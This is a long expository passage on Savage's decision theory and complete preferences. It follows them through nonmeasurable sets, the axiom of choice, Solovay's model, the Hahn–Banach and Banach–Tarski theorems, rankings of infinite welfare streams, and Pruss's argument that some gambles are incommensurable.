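- P6: If the agent prefers one act to another, she can divide the states into finitely many events so unlikely that changing either act's consequence on any one of them leaves the preference in place.
- P7: If an act is no better than any consequence that another act might have, it is no better than that other act, and likewise with "no worse". This also holds when the agent considers only the states in a given event.

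The first sentence of P1 rules out preferring each of two acts to the other. An agent with a gap satisfies it, because she prefers neither act. The second sentence rules out gaps. Suppose she prefers 51 cents to 50 cents but has no preference between the lamp bet and either amount. Then she doesn't prefer 51 cents to the bet, or the bet to 50 cents, so P1 implies that she doesn't prefer 51 cents to 50 cents, which contradicts her preference.

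Savage gave little argument for excluding such an agent. He distrusted introspection and wanted preferences to show in decisions, so he proposed to detect indifference by sweetening one act with what he called a small bonus. He admitted that this partly begs the question, because the tester must already know what counts as a small bonus. He also considered letting some acts be incomparable, which would fit the feeling of indecision. He guessed that this would be "a blind alley", losing much power for little gain in realism, but added that only enthusiastic exploration could settle the matter.

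The requirement to rank every act faces a difficulty unrelated to measure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, P3 is plausible only if consequences are described in detail, for instance as "drinking lemonade in hot weather". But then some act has this consequence in states where the weather is cold, and no agent could perform that act. This objection does not rule out bets on nonmeasurable sets, because an agent can receive a dollar in any state without contradiction.

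### Why the probability is only finitely additive

P1 to P5 turn preferences over bets into a comparative probability that satisfies de Finetti's four axioms. Savage added P6 to get numerical probabilities without directly assuming that some events are equally likely. He argued that P6 is plausible because the agent can toss a coin many times. She doesn't have to think the coin is fair, as long as she considers every particular sequence of heads and tails very unlikely.

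Savage derived from P6 that, for every n, the agent can divide the states into n events that are almost equally likely, meaning that no r of them are together more likely than any r + 1 of them. He then let k be the largest number of these events that are together no more likely than a given event X. The probability of X is the limit of k/n as n grows.

Applying the procedure to Dorr's lamp shows how much P1 requires. If the rim is divided into 1,000 arcs that the agent considers equally likely, then for every k from 0 to 1,000 she must judge whether the lamp is more likely, less likely, or exactly as likely to light as the pointer is to stop in the first k arcs. Her answers determine her probability that the lamp lights to within a thousandth, although nothing in the story supports one set of answers over another.

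Additivity of comparisons applies to one pair of events at a time, and applying it repeatedly covers any finite number of events. No postulate relates the probability of an infinite union to the probabilities of its parts, so countable additivity does not follow. Savage's example was Banach's extension of length to all subsets of the interval. An agent who ranks events by this measure meets every condition Savage placed on comparative probability, but Vitali's argument shows that the measure is not countably additive. When countable additivity fails, the postulates can also conflict with some versions of dominance.

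Wakker (1993), in *Clarification of some mathematical misunderstandings about Savage's foundations of statistics, 1954*, goes further, stating that the probability in Savage's model cannot be countably additive. Wakker observes that the model needs infinitely many states but not uncountably many. If there are only countably many, P6 gives each state probability 0, and countable additivity fails as it does in the lottery over the whole numbers. If the states are the points of an interval, the theorem of Banach and Kuratowski also rules out countable additivity, but only under the continuum hypothesis.

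Savage said that no countably additive measure both extends length to all sets and gives congruent sets the same measure, and Vitali's argument proves this. Liu's criticism of Savage leaves out the congruence requirement, without which the claim depends on the set theory one assumes. Savage's argument is weaker where he contrasts this failure with the success of finite additivity on the interval, because in three dimensions finite additivity fails too. His more general reason for not assuming countable additivity does not depend on dimension: he knew of no argument that violating it is unreasonable, and many people find it natural to spread probability evenly over the whole numbers.

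P6 also makes every event of probability 0 exactly as likely as the impossible event, which some theorists reject. Bernard Koopman objected that a mathematical point on a marksman's bullet might hit a given mathematical line on the wall, so this should be more likely than the bullet's hitting nothing at all. Philosophers now call the principle behind his objection regularity. Savage replied that real bullets and targets have dots and bands rather than points and lines, and that how to treat the idealised case is a matter of taste.

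### Savage on unmeasurable sets

Savage knew that probability theory usually leaves some sets without a probability. He saw no technical obstacle to doing the same and thought it might be mildly preferable, but it would have complicated his exposition.

He asked the reader to imagine a cube of volume 1 and a person for whom the probability of each box inside it equals the box's volume. He wrote that it is natural for this person to assign every measurable set a probability equal to its volume too. Comparisons between nonmeasurable sets seemed to him to have no bearing on reality. But he also saw a case for admitting all sets, because doing so is simpler and no feature of reality corresponds to a person's being able to compare only some of them.

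The Banach–Tarski paradox was the deciding consideration for Savage. A person should be free to consider any two congruent sets equally likely, and the paradox shows that she cannot if every set has a probability. Savage thought it "a little more graceful to abstain from comparison between the more bizarre sets" than to give up everyday ideas of symmetry. He added that someone who does not insist on comparing all events should not insist on comparing all acts either.

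Savage's remedy was to restrict the domain rather than allow incomplete preferences. He would admit only events from a collection closed under complements and countable unions, such as the measurable sets, and only acts suitably defined in terms of those events. P1 would still require complete preferences over the remaining acts. He did not discuss whether a rational agent should exclude the other bets or keep them and have incomplete preferences.

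Working with such a restricted domain, Villegas added a condition called monotone continuity in 1964. If each event in an endless sequence is contained in the one before, and every one of them is at least as likely as some event A, then the event that they all happen must also be at least as likely as A. The lottery over the whole numbers violates this condition. The events "at least 1", "at least 2", "at least 3" and so on are all certain, but no number belongs to all of them, so the event that they all happen is impossible.

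Villegas proved that if comparisons satisfy this condition, and the agent can always divide an event that has some likelihood into smaller events that each have some likelihood, then exactly one probability fits the comparisons, and it is countably additive. Length on the measurable subsets of the rim is an example. He also proved that any comparisons that meet Savage's conditions extend to monotonely continuous ones, and concluded that requiring the new condition loses no generality. But if the original comparisons violate the condition, the extension must add new events as limits. In a lottery of this kind, one of these events would in effect be drawing a number larger than every whole number.

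Niiniluoto, in *A Note on Fine and Tight Qualitative Probabilities* (1972), corrected a step in Savage's derivation of probabilities, though Savage's result still held. He also strengthened Villegas's theorem.

### Utility without completeness

The economist Robert Aumann began the exploration that Savage had called for. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), he called completeness perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory. He argued that, like the other axioms, it describes real people inaccurately, but unlike them, it is hard to accept even as an ideal. He doubted that rationality requires a person to make choices about highly hypothetical situations she will never face, or choices too complex for her to judge.

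Aumann kept the lotteries of von Neumann and Morgenstern and looked for a utility function that gives the preferred lottery the higher value whenever the agent has a preference. But the function also gives different values to lotteries that she does not rank, so her preferences can't be inferred from it. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom: A Correction*, Aumann (1964) reported that one of the main theorems was false as stated and needed stronger assumptions.

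Using many utility functions recovers the missing information. In *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001) proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy the standard axioms other than completeness, and the prizes meet a technical condition, then there is a set of utility functions such that the agent finds one lottery at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. The agent who cannot choose between law and poetry might have one function that ranks law well ahead and another that ranks poetry well ahead. An extra dollar for lawyers changes neither ranking, so the agent still has no preference between the two careers and is not indifferent between them.

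The agent has no trouble ranking a dollar above nothing, so a gap in preferences about the lamp bet calls for a set of probabilities rather than a set of utility functions. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2012) distinguishes indecisiveness in tastes, represented by many utility functions and one probability, from indecisiveness in beliefs. The standard model for beliefs uses one utility function and many probabilities, and the agent prefers one act to another only if the first has higher expected utility under every probability.

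Suppose the set contains every finitely additive probability that agrees with length on the measurable sets of the rim. By de Finetti's extension theorem, some members give the lamp a probability near 0 and others near 1, so the agent has no preference between the lamp bet and 50 cents. For bets on the mixed event in the right half, unanimity gives her the same preferences as the event's inner and outer measures do, without her settling on a probability for either event.

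### Filling the gaps

Each probability in the set would rank all gambles by itself. An agent who ranks gambles only where the probabilities all agree can therefore satisfy Richard Jeffrey's compromise, at least if the other rules of rationality are only transitivity and additivity. She can fill the gaps in her preferences by following one of the probabilities, which preserves every preference on which they all strictly agree.

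Whether an agent's preferences are extendible in Jeffrey's sense depends on what the completed ranking must satisfy. Someone who holds only the four judgments about five states can extend them to a total ranking with additive comparisons, but not to a ranking by probability. Extendibility also depends on the set of options. Jeffrey's decision theory ranks propositions, and Ethan Bolker's theorem for it assumes complete preferences over a collection in which every proposition divides into more specific ones. The collection of all sets of states does not meet this condition, because a set with one state cannot be divided.

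If transitivity is the only other rule, gaps in a preference ordering can always be filled. Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that every partial order extends to a total one. Suppose x and y are incomparable, and we put y above x. We must also put everything at or above y over everything at or below x. This cannot create a cycle, because a cycle would mean that y was already at or below x, so the two were comparable. With finitely many options, we repeat the step until no gaps are left. With infinitely many, a form of the axiom of choice guarantees an order that no further step can extend. We can treat options that tie as a single option.

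Nothing in these steps protects additivity. Let there be three states, and start with the rule that a set ranks above each smaller set it contains. This leaves {1} and {2} incomparable, and also {1, 3} and {2, 3}. Szpilrajn's theorem allows us to fill these gaps separately, and one of the resulting total orders, from least to most likely, is

∅, {2}, {1}, {3}, {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3}, {1, 2, 3}.

Here {1} ranks above {2}, but adding state 3 to both reverses the comparison. To keep additivity, we would have to check what each new comparison implies for all the other sets.

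A complete ranking can preserve symmetry if it need not be additive. For example, an agent could rank all events on the rim by outer measure. This ranking is complete and transitive, agrees with length, and treats rotated sets alike. But the blessed points, the unblessed points and the whole rim all have outer measure 1, so they tie. Since adding the unblessed points to the blessed ones makes no difference, additivity would require the unblessed points to be no likelier than the impossible event, yet this ranking makes them as likely as the certain event.

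On the rim, Banach's measure gives a better completion, which is both symmetric and additive. On the sphere, an agent who starts by comparing only sets that have an area must give up symmetry or additivity to compare the rest. She can rank all sets by outer measure and lose additivity, or she can use de Finetti's theorem to extend area to a finitely additive probability, which cannot be symmetric by Hausdorff's theorem. If rationality requires symmetry even for sets without an area, she cannot fill the gaps in her ranking in the way Jeffrey requires.

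## How much of the axiom of choice a complete ranking needs, 1970–2010

Every nonmeasurable event discussed so far, from Vitali's set to Robinson's four pieces, comes from the axiom of choice. An agent who rejects the axiom can keep complete preferences, symmetry and a universal domain all at once for bets on a spinner. But de Finetti's extension of coherent prices to all gambles also uses part of the axiom, and that part alone implies the Banach–Tarski paradox.

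### A model in which every set has a length

In 1964 Robert Solovay took up a problem that Paul Cohen had suggested, whether every set of real numbers could be measurable if we give up the axiom of choice. In *A Model of Set-Theory*, Solovay (1970) showed that the answer is yes by building a model, a mathematical structure in which given axioms are true. In this model the axioms of ZF hold and every set of real numbers is Lebesgue measurable. Anything provable from ZF is true in every model of ZF, so no proof from ZF can establish that nonmeasurable sets exist.

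The full axiom of choice fails in the model, but a weaker principle called dependent choice holds. It allows an infinite sequence of choices, each of which may depend on earlier ones. Vitali's construction needs a stronger principle, because the points of the rim form uncountably many families, too many for a sequence of choices to cover. Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, points out that almost all of formal economics and classical analysis needs only dependent choice.

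Solovay used Cohen's method of forcing, which enlarges a model of set theory by adding new sets. Suppose a formula defines a set A of real numbers in the enlarged model, using a particular real number. An intermediate model contains this number but only some of the added sets. Solovay arranged the enlargement so that the intermediate model has only countably many sets of measure 0, as counted in the enlarged model. Almost every real number therefore lies outside all of these sets, and Solovay called such numbers random. Whether a random number belongs to A depends only on which measurable sets of the intermediate model contain it. A therefore matches a measurable set except on a set of measure 0, so A is measurable. Solovay's final model keeps only the sets that can be defined in roughly this way.

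The counting step needs an inaccessible cardinal, which is an uncountable size that cannot be reached by taking all the subsets of a smaller set or by combining fewer than that many smaller sets. ZFC cannot prove that such a size exists. Saharon Shelah proved in 1984 that Solovay's result depends on it, contrary to Solovay's guess. According to *Any function I can actually write down is measurable, right?* (2025), the measurability of all sets at one fairly low level of complexity already implies that ZFC is consistent, which ZFC cannot prove about itself. Keeping dependent choice and assuming that all sets are measurable therefore carries a greater risk of inconsistency than accepting ZFC.

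### What an agent could rank there

Solovay's model contains no set like Dorr's blessed points. Every set of stopping points on the rim has a length, so an agent can compare any two events by length. Her ranking is total and countably additive, and it ranks every set equal to its rotations. Every gamble with bounded payoffs has an average, so she can also have complete preferences over these gambles. The same holds on the sphere, where every set has an area and Robinson's pieces do not exist. The conflict between completeness and symmetry therefore does not follow from ZF and dependent choice.

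But her ranking is not regular. A single stopping point has length 0, so she considers it no likelier than the impossible event, although the pointer could stop there.

One thing she loses is a probability for the lottery over the whole numbers. Solovay observed that his model contains no finitely additive probability that covers all sets of whole numbers and gives each single number 0. *Purely finitely additive measures are non-constructible objects* (Lauwers 2010) shows more generally that ZF cannot prove that finitely additive measures of this kind exist.

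Solovay's observation relies on the fact that every set in the model also has the Baire property, a topological counterpart of measurability. Suppose there were such a probability P. Adding or removing finitely many numbers would not change P(S) for any set S, so by the Baire property P(S) would be the same for every "typical" S. A typical set meets every requirement on an infinite list, where each requirement can still be met after any finite part of the set has been settled. If we choose the list suitably, the complement of a typical set is also typical, so the common value must be 1/2. But we can build three typical sets that do not overlap. We add numbers to one set to meet its next requirement, keep those numbers out of the other two, and then move on to another set. The probabilities of the three sets would add up to 3/2, which is impossible.

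An agent in this model could price a ticket that pays a dollar at zero if it is on a finite set of numbers, and at a dollar if it is on a set that omits only finitely many numbers. These prices are coherent, but she could not extend them coherently to tickets on all sets of numbers, so de Finetti's extension theorem fails in this model.

### The Hahn–Banach theorem

De Finetti's theorem follows from the more general Hahn–Banach theorem, which Hans Hahn and Stefan Banach proved in the late 1920s. Suppose an agent sets prices for some gambles and for every gamble she can form by adding and scaling them. If her prices are additive and never exceed a gamble's highest possible payoff, she can extend them to all bounded gambles without breaking either rule.

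The Hahn–Banach theorem is weaker than the axiom of choice. *Some problems in functional analysis inspired by Hahn Banach type theorems* (2013) states that choice implies the ultrafilter theorem, which implies Hahn–Banach, and that neither implication is reversible. Solovay's model shows that dependent choice does not imply Hahn–Banach.

Asking for less than a full extension does not obviously reduce how much of the axiom of choice is needed. A bounded functional is, in effect, an additive pricing rule under which the size of a gamble's price is at most a fixed multiple of the gamble's size. Banach spaces are a broad class of spaces that includes the bounded gambles on any set of states. Luxemburg and Väth (2001), in *The Existence of Non-Trivial Bounded Functionals Implies the Hahn-Banach Extension Theorem*, prove that if every Banach space has a bounded functional that is not zero everywhere,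 the whole Hahn–Banach theorem follows.

Banach's symmetric measure on all subsets of the line and the plane also follows from this theorem. McNulty (2011), in *Banach Tarski Paradox/Line*, recalls that the contrast with the Banach-Tarski paradox amused Tarski, because someone who doubted the axiom of choice had as much reason to doubt this result as the paradox. Shipman (2006), in *Query concerning measure*, explains that the theorem yields a finitely additive measure in every dimension that shifts leave unchanged. In three or more dimensions, rotations are the only obstacle to a symmetric measure.

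### From extended prices to doubled spheres

Vitali and Hausdorff used the axiom of choice to select a point from each of infinitely many families. The Hahn–Banach theorem can give all the families at once a finitely additive probability over their respective members, but it does not select points.

De Finetti's bets show how extending prices to all events can give every family a finitely additive probability without selecting a point from each family. Each state is a finite list that names one point from each of finitely many families. For every family, the agent pays a dollar for a ticket that pays a dollar if the list includes a point from that family. These prices are coherent because, for any finite number of families, some list includes a point from each, and in that state all their tickets pay exactly what they cost. If she can extend her prices coherently to all events, then for each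 family F and each subset A of F, she has a price for the event that the list names a point of F that lies in A. For a fixed F, these prices form a finitely additive probability on F.

Foreman and Wehrung (1991), in *The Hahn-Banach theorem implies the existence of a non-Lebesgue measurable set*, applied this idea to the sphere. Words in the two rotations s and t again sort its points into families, called orbits, once we leave out the poles of every word. For any point x and any point y in its orbit, exactly one word takes x to y.

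Sofi (2026) presents the argument in *Life without "choice"*. It starts by supposing that every set on the sphere has an area. Let W be any set of words. For each point x, we take the points to which the words in W carry x and find their probability in the orbit of x. Averaging this probability over all x, weighted by area, gives a finitely additive probability for W. The average stays the same if we put one more turn before every word in W, because this amounts to starting from a rotated point, and rotation does not affect the average. The group of words would therefore be amenable. But it is not, because we can double the set of words, so some set on the sphere must lack an area. It follows that some set of real numbers is nonmeasurable too.

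*The Hahn-Banach theorem implies the Banach-Tarski paradox* (Pawlikowski, 1991), a two-page paper in the same issue of *Fundamenta Mathematicae*, went further. In Hausdorff's proof, a point's address gives the way back to the representative of its orbit. Pawlikowski replaced the representative with a rule for calling some subsets of each orbit "large". Given a probability on each orbit, we can call a subset large if its probability is greater than 1/2.

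We can picture each orbit as a tree in which s, s⁻¹, t and t⁻¹ lead from every point to its four neighbours. Removing a point x splits the rest of its orbit into four branches, one for each neighbour. At least two branches have probability below 1/2, because three with probability 1/2 or more would add up to more than 1. We assign to x its neighbours on two such branches, choosing the first two in a fixed order if more than two qualify.

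No two points claim the same neighbour. Suppose x claims its neighbour y. The branch from y through x contains everything outside the branch from x that contains y, so it is large. A point cannot have two large branches, since its branches do not overlap. Any point that claims y must be next to y on a large branch, so only x claims y.

Every point has now been assigned two others, and no point has been assigned twice. We sort the points into four pieces according to the turn that takes each point to its first assigned point, and rotate each piece by that turn. The rotated pieces do not overlap. Doing the same with the second assigned points gives another copy of the set that does not overlap the first, so the set can be cut up and rotated to fit inside itself twice. A standard argument due to Banach turns this into an exact doubling, which extends to the omitted points and to the solid ball.

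Pruss (2013) wrote that the axiom of choice guarantees some probabilities, through the extension theorem, and rules out others, through the Banach–Tarski paradox. By Pawlikowski's theorem, any principle strong enough to guarantee the extensions in general also implies the paradox. A theorist who claims that coherent agents can always complete their prices, whatever the set of states, must therefore accept that the sphere has a paradoxical decomposition and that no complete pricing of bets on it is symmetric. Rejecting the full axiom of choice does not avoid these consequences unless the theorist also gives up the general claim.

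An individual agent does not always need that guarantee. In Solovay's model, she can price every bet on the spinner because every event has a length. Pawlikowski's argument depends only on whether a subset is likelier than the rest of its orbit, so philosophers could later apply it to comparisons of likelihood that don't use numbers.

### Complete rankings of infinite streams

Economists met the same problem when they tried to rank futures for an endless sequence of generations. Each future is described by a stream, which lists the welfare of generation 1, generation 2, and so on. Henry Sidgwick and Frank Ramsey thought it wrong to give later generations less weight because of when they live. The usual minimal condition for treating generations equally is finite anonymity, under which exchanging the welfare levels of finitely many generations produces an equally good stream.

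A ranking should also respond to improvements. Economists use three versions of this requirement, named after Vilfredo Pareto. Under weak Pareto, a stream is better if every generation is better off. Under intermediate Pareto, it is better if infinitely many generations are better off and none is worse off. Under strong Pareto, it is better if at least one generation is better off and none is worse off.

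These conditions also apply to gambles. A stream assigns a number to each whole number, just as a gamble on the lottery assigns a prize to each ticket. Finite anonymity then means that exchanging the prizes of finitely many tickets makes a gamble neither better nor worse, and strong Pareto is a form of dominance.

In 1980 Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved that a complete, transitive ranking can satisfy finite anonymity and strong Pareto. He first ranked one stream above another if, after rearranging finitely many of its entries, it gives no generation less and some generation more. This leaves most pairs unranked, and Svensson ranked the rest using Szpilrajn's theorem, which relies on the axiom of choice. Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel conjectured in 2003 that nobody could explicitly describe such a ranking, even one that satisfies only weak Pareto. Zame, and Lauwers (2009) in *Ordering infinite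 utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, confirmed versions of the conjecture by different routes. All their results assume completeness, transitivity and finite anonymity.

| Result | Possible welfare levels | Sensitivity to improvements | What must exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zame | All numbers from 0 to 1 | Weak Pareto | A nonmeasurable set |
| Zame | 0 and 1 | Strong Pareto | A nonmeasurable set |
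| Lauwers | 0 and 1 | Intermediate Pareto | A non-Ramsey set |

The welfare levels matter because weak Pareto is easy to satisfy when the only levels are 0 and 1. Every generation can then be better off only if the stream changes from all zeros to all ones, so we can put the stream of all ones at the top and let all the others tie. This ranking does not require the axiom of choice. *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (2026) recounts Ram Sewak Dubey's 2011 result that weak Pareto already leads to a non-Ramsey set if some of the welfare levels are ordered like the integers, with no highest or lowest among them.

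Zame's proof for levels 0 and 1 starts with two random streams, with a fair coin toss for each generation in each stream. Zame assumes, for contradiction, that the set of pairs in which the first stream is at least as good as the second is measurable. Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage proved that an event that depends on an infinite sequence of coin tosses, and is unaffected by rearranging finitely many of them, has probability 0 or 1. Finite anonymity therefore implies that the chance of the first stream being strictly better is 0 or 1. The second stream has the same chance of being strictly better, and both chances cannot be 1, so almost all pairs are ties.

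It follows that some stream z ties with almost every stream. Suppose we reverse the welfare of generation 1 in every stream that ties with z. By strong Pareto, each reversed stream is strictly better or worse than the original, so it no longer ties with z. But reversing one fair coin toss doesn't change probabilities, so almost every stream is also one of these reversed streams. Almost every stream would then both tie with z and not tie with it.

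Zame also stated that any such ranking, measurable or not, strictly ranks almost no pairs. Greinecker and Nielsen, in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?: Correction*, refute this with a complete ranking that satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity and has almost no ties. Zame's results about nonmeasurable sets still hold, because their proofs use the claim only for measurable rankings.

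Lauwers worked with infinite sets of dates. A collection of such sets is non-Ramsey if every infinite set of dates has infinite subsets both inside and outside the collection. Given the dates n₁, n₂, n₃ and so on, we compare two streams. In both, every generation before n₁ has welfare 0. From n₁ on, stream A gives generations welfare 1 until just before n₂, 0 until just before n₃, 1 until just before n₄, and so on, and stream B swaps the ones and zeros. We put the set of dates in the collection if B is better than A.

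Suppose B is better than A, and delete the date n₁. The new A is the old B, and the new B is the old A without its first block of ones. Lauwers assumes that a stream is at least as good as another if no generation is worse off in it, so the new B is no better than the old A. The new B is therefore worse than the new A, and the smaller set of dates falls outside the collection. If a set of dates starts outside the collection, other deletions produce a subset inside it. Here intermediate Pareto breaks any tie between the two streams, and finite anonymity allows a finite gain to offset a finite loss elsewhere. Adrian Mathias had shown that Solovay's model contains no non-Ramsey sets, so ZF and dependent choice cannot prove that Lauwers's ranking exists.

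A free ultrafilter is enough to produce such a ranking. It classes some sets of whole numbers as large. For every set, either the set or its complement is large, but not both. The overlap of two large sets is large, any set that contains a large set is large, and no finite set is large. One stream then counts as at least as good as another if its total welfare over the first n generations is at least as high for a large set of values of n. But nobody can fully describe the ultrafilter, so the definition does not settle every comparison. Dubey and Laguzzi (2020), in *Social welfare relations and irregular sets*, prove that complete rankings with these properties need strictly more choice than nonmeasurable sets or non-Ramsey sets do. They also derive a set without the Baire property from such a ranking. Shelah showed that all sets can have that property without any assumption about inaccessible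 cardinals, so doubts about whether such cardinals are consistent are not grounds for dismissing these limits on explicit rankings.

An agent who accepts the axiom of choice also faces a limit. Solovay built a second model in which the axiom holds and every set of real numbers that a formula can define from a countable sequence of ordinals (the numbers that extend counting into the infinite) is measurable. Zame concluded that no formula can be proved in ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory including choice, to define a ranking of streams with all the required properties. Some formula might still define one, but nobody could prove from those axioms that it did. The agent can therefore know that suitable complete preferences exist without being able to specify any.

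### The division paradox

Giving up choice also has a strange consequence. If all sets of real numbers are measurable, we can divide the real numbers into more classes than there are real numbers. Wagon (2017), in *It Is Best to Accept the Banach Tarski Paradox*, compares this to the National Football League, which has 1,696 players in 32 teams. We could assign the players to more teams, but if every team has a player and nobody plays for two teams, there can never be more teams than players.

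The classes are Vitali's families, formed on the whole line instead of the rim. In 1964 Jan Mycielski proved, without the axiom of choice, that we can assign a different family to each real number, so there are at least as many families as numbers. Sierpiński had proved in 1916 that if all sets are measurable, we cannot assign a different real number to each family, so there are then more families than numbers.

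Sierpiński's half has a short proof on the rim. Suppose each family could be labeled with its own real number, and give every point its family's label. For any number q, the set of points with labels below q is unchanged by rotation through any rational fraction of a turn, and a measurable set like this must have length 0 or 1. If these sets were measurable for every q, almost all points would have the same label. That is impossible, because the points with any one label form a single family, which is countable and so has length 0. At least one of the sets is therefore nonmeasurable.

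Blass and Kulshreshtha find it remarkable that the same families that produce a nonmeasurable set with the axiom of choice produce this paradox when every set is measurable. They add that the paradox also follows if every set has the Baire property. Wagon considers it obvious that a set cannot be divided into more parts than it has members, and therefore sees the paradox as a reason to keep the axiom of choice and accept Banach and Tarski's doubled ball. A defender of Solovay's model could reply that "more" here means only that we can assign a different family to each number but cannot assign a different number to each family. Our experience with teams and players may be a poor guide to infinite sets without choice.

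## The 2014 argument from the Banach–Tarski paradox to incomplete preferences

In Solovay's model, an agent who compares all events on a spinner by length must treat a stop at any particular point as no likelier than an impossible event. The philosopher Alexander Pruss considered an agent who rejects this because she would rather win a prize in more possible states than in fewer. In work from 2013 and 2014, he proved that if she can still rank every event, the Banach–Tarski paradox follows without the axiom of choice. He concluded that, whether or not we accept the axiom, some pairs of gambles are incommensurable, meaning that neither gamble is better and they are not equally good.

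### A ranking that implies the paradox

Suppose a relation ranks all sets of points in the interval from 0 to 1. Let A ≤ B mean that A ranks no higher than B, and A < B that A ranks strictly lower. The ranking is a total preorder if it is transitive and if, for any two sets, A ≤ B or B ≤ A. It therefore has no gaps, but it may have ties. Pruss considers total preorders that meet two conditions:

- If B contains A, then A ≤ B.
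- If A and B do not overlap, B is not empty, and A ≤ B, then A < A∪B.

His theorem is that if such a ranking exists, the Banach–Tarski paradox holds. The proof uses only ZF.

The second condition includes regularity. If A is the empty set, then A ≤ B by the first condition, so every nonempty set B must rank strictly above the empty set. The second condition does not include additivity, since the order on the sets of three states used earlier to show how Szpilrajn's method can break additivity meets both of Pruss's conditions. Neither condition involves rotations, although the paradox is about moving pieces of a ball.

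In ZF, we can pair off the points of the interval with the points of three-dimensional space, so a ranking of the subsets of the interval gives us a ranking of the subsets of space. The pairing doesn't preserve distances, but this doesn't matter because the two conditions depend only on which sets overlap or contain each other.

The ranking replaces the axiom of choice in Hausdorff's proof. We can rank the subsets of a single orbit under the rotations s and t without the axiom by listing its points and giving them probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. *Totality, Regularity, and Cardinality in Probability Theory* (Mancosu and Massas 2023) uses such a probability to show that regularity is easy to satisfy on a countable set. But to list an orbit we need a starting point, and Hausdorff's proof needed the axiom to choose one in each of uncountably many orbits. A ranking of all sets covers every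 orbit at once, so we don't have to choose any points.

### Four parts of an orbit

Let O be an orbit. Pruss in effect calls a subset A of O large if O−A < A, where O−A is the part of O outside A. A set and its complement cannot both be large. If A is large, so is any subset A′ of O that contains A, because O−A′ lies inside O−A and therefore O−A′ ≤ O−A < A ≤ A′.

Suppose B₁, B₂, B₃ and B₄ are nonempty parts of O that do not overlap. At most one of them is large. If B₁ is large, then O−B₂ is also large because it contains B₁, so B₂ is not large. By the same reasoning, neither B₃ nor B₄ is large.

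At least one of the four parts has a large complement. At most one part is large, so at least three are not, and we can suppose that these are B₁, B₂ and B₃. Since B₁ is not large, it does not rank above O−B₁. The ranking compares every pair of sets, so B₁ ≤ O−B₁. The same holds for B₂ and B₃. If any of these three parts ranks strictly below its complement, that complement is large and the claim holds.

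The remaining possibility is that all three parts tie with their complements. B₁ lies inside O−B₂, which ties with B₂, so B₁ ≤ B₂. The same argument works for every other pair in either order, so all three parts tie with one another. Pruss's second condition gives B₁ < B₁∪B₂. But B₁∪B₂ lies inside O−B₃, so B₁ < O−B₃. Since B₁ ties with B₃, B₃ < O−B₃, which contradicts the assumption that B₃ ties with its complement.

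This proof would fail for an agent with an incomplete ranking, who might not rank B₁ and O−B₁ against each other. It would also fail for an agent who considered B₁, B₂ and their union equally likely.

Pawlikowski had shown that a rule for calling subsets of each orbit large produces the paradox if it has the properties just proved. In the tree picture of an orbit, four branches meet at each point x, and we need to assign x its neighbours on two branches with large complements. Two such branches always exist. If one branch is large, the other three have large complements. If none is large, each branch ranks no higher than its complement. As shown above, three branches cannot all tie with their complements, so at least two rank strictly lower. As in the proof with probabilities, no neighbour is assigned to two points, and we can double the sphere by rotating finitely many pieces.

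The proof compares only subsets of orbits, which are all countable. These subsets have area 0 on the sphere, so an agent who judges likelihood by area considers each as likely as the impossible event. The theorem does not affect her, because it depends on strict comparisons between events with the same ordinary probability.

### Filling the gaps without the axiom of choice

Pruss derives the corollary that Szpilrajn's theorem implies the Banach–Tarski paradox. Suppose that every partial order extends to a total preorder that preserves its strict comparisons. We can then extend the partial order that ranks each subset of the interval strictly above its proper subsets. The resulting ranking meets both of Pruss's conditions for deriving the paradox, because A∪B contains A, and strictly contains it whenever B has a point outside A.

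If ZF is consistent, it cannot prove the paradox, so it cannot prove the extension principle either. In Solovay's model the paradox is false, and no ranking meets Pruss's conditions. An agent in this model might start with only a preference for betting on a set over betting on any of its proper subsets. Even if the only other rule she follows is transitivity, she cannot fill all the gaps in her preferences. Richard Jeffrey's compromise permits gaps only if the agent could fill them, so by that standard she is irrational because of a preference that looks harmless.

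### The dilemma

Pruss turns the theorem into an argument about rational preference by considering both the case where a ranking with the two properties exists and the case where none does.

Suppose the Banach–Tarski decomposition does not exist, and an agent prefers a dollar bet on a set to a dollar bet on any of its proper subsets. No complete ranking of bets preserves all these preferences and also meets Pruss's conditions, so some of the bets must be incommensurable.

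If the ranking does exist, the Banach–Tarski paradox holds, and no finitely additive probability on all subsets of a ball stays the same when we move the subsets rigidly. Pruss infers that some subsets are incomparable in likelihood and that bets on them are also incomparable.

Savage already knew that the Banach–Tarski paradox was a problem for an agent who wants to rank everything. But someone who rejected the axiom of choice could dismiss the problem by denying that the sets behind it exist. The same reply was available against Alan Hájek's objections to orthodox probability. In *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, Hájek proves that every probability assignment has uncountably many "trouble spots", where a genuine possibility has probability 0, an infinitesimal probability, a vague one or none at all. Pruss's argument is meant to hold without the axiom of choice, so it also applies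 to someone who has no opinion about the axiom.

### Complete rankings that ignore some possibilities

An agent can have complete preferences even if Pruss's ranking does not exist. If she is certain that the pointer will stop at one particular point, she can value each gamble at the prize it pays there, and so rank all gambles without the axiom of choice. Her ranking violates Pruss's second condition because any two sets that omit the point tie with each other and with their union.

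Few agents would have grounds for such certainty. The agent who goes by length in Solovay's model is more reasonable, and she violates Pruss's condition only by ignoring differences between sets of length 0. If rationality does not require regularity, neither agent has to leave any bets unranked, and this half of the dilemma gives no reason to accept incomplete preferences.

She might try to satisfy regularity by comparing lengths first and breaking ties in favour of a set over its proper subsets. For three points x, y and z, this rule does not rank {x} against {y} or {y, z}. If she were indifferent in both cases, transitivity would make her indifferent between {y} and {y, z}, but she prefers to bet on {y, z}. She therefore needs a further rule, such as counting the points. Counting settles the comparisons between finite sets, but by Pruss's theorem no rule settles all comparisons between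 infinite sets in Solovay's model.

### Why a single point might matter

Two bets illustrate the usual reason for regularity. One ticket pays a dollar if the pointer stops in the right half of the rim. The other pays a dollar in those cases and also if the pointer stops at one particular point on the left. The second ticket never pays less, and in one possible state it pays more. An agent who is indifferent between them is willing to give up a possible dollar for nothing.

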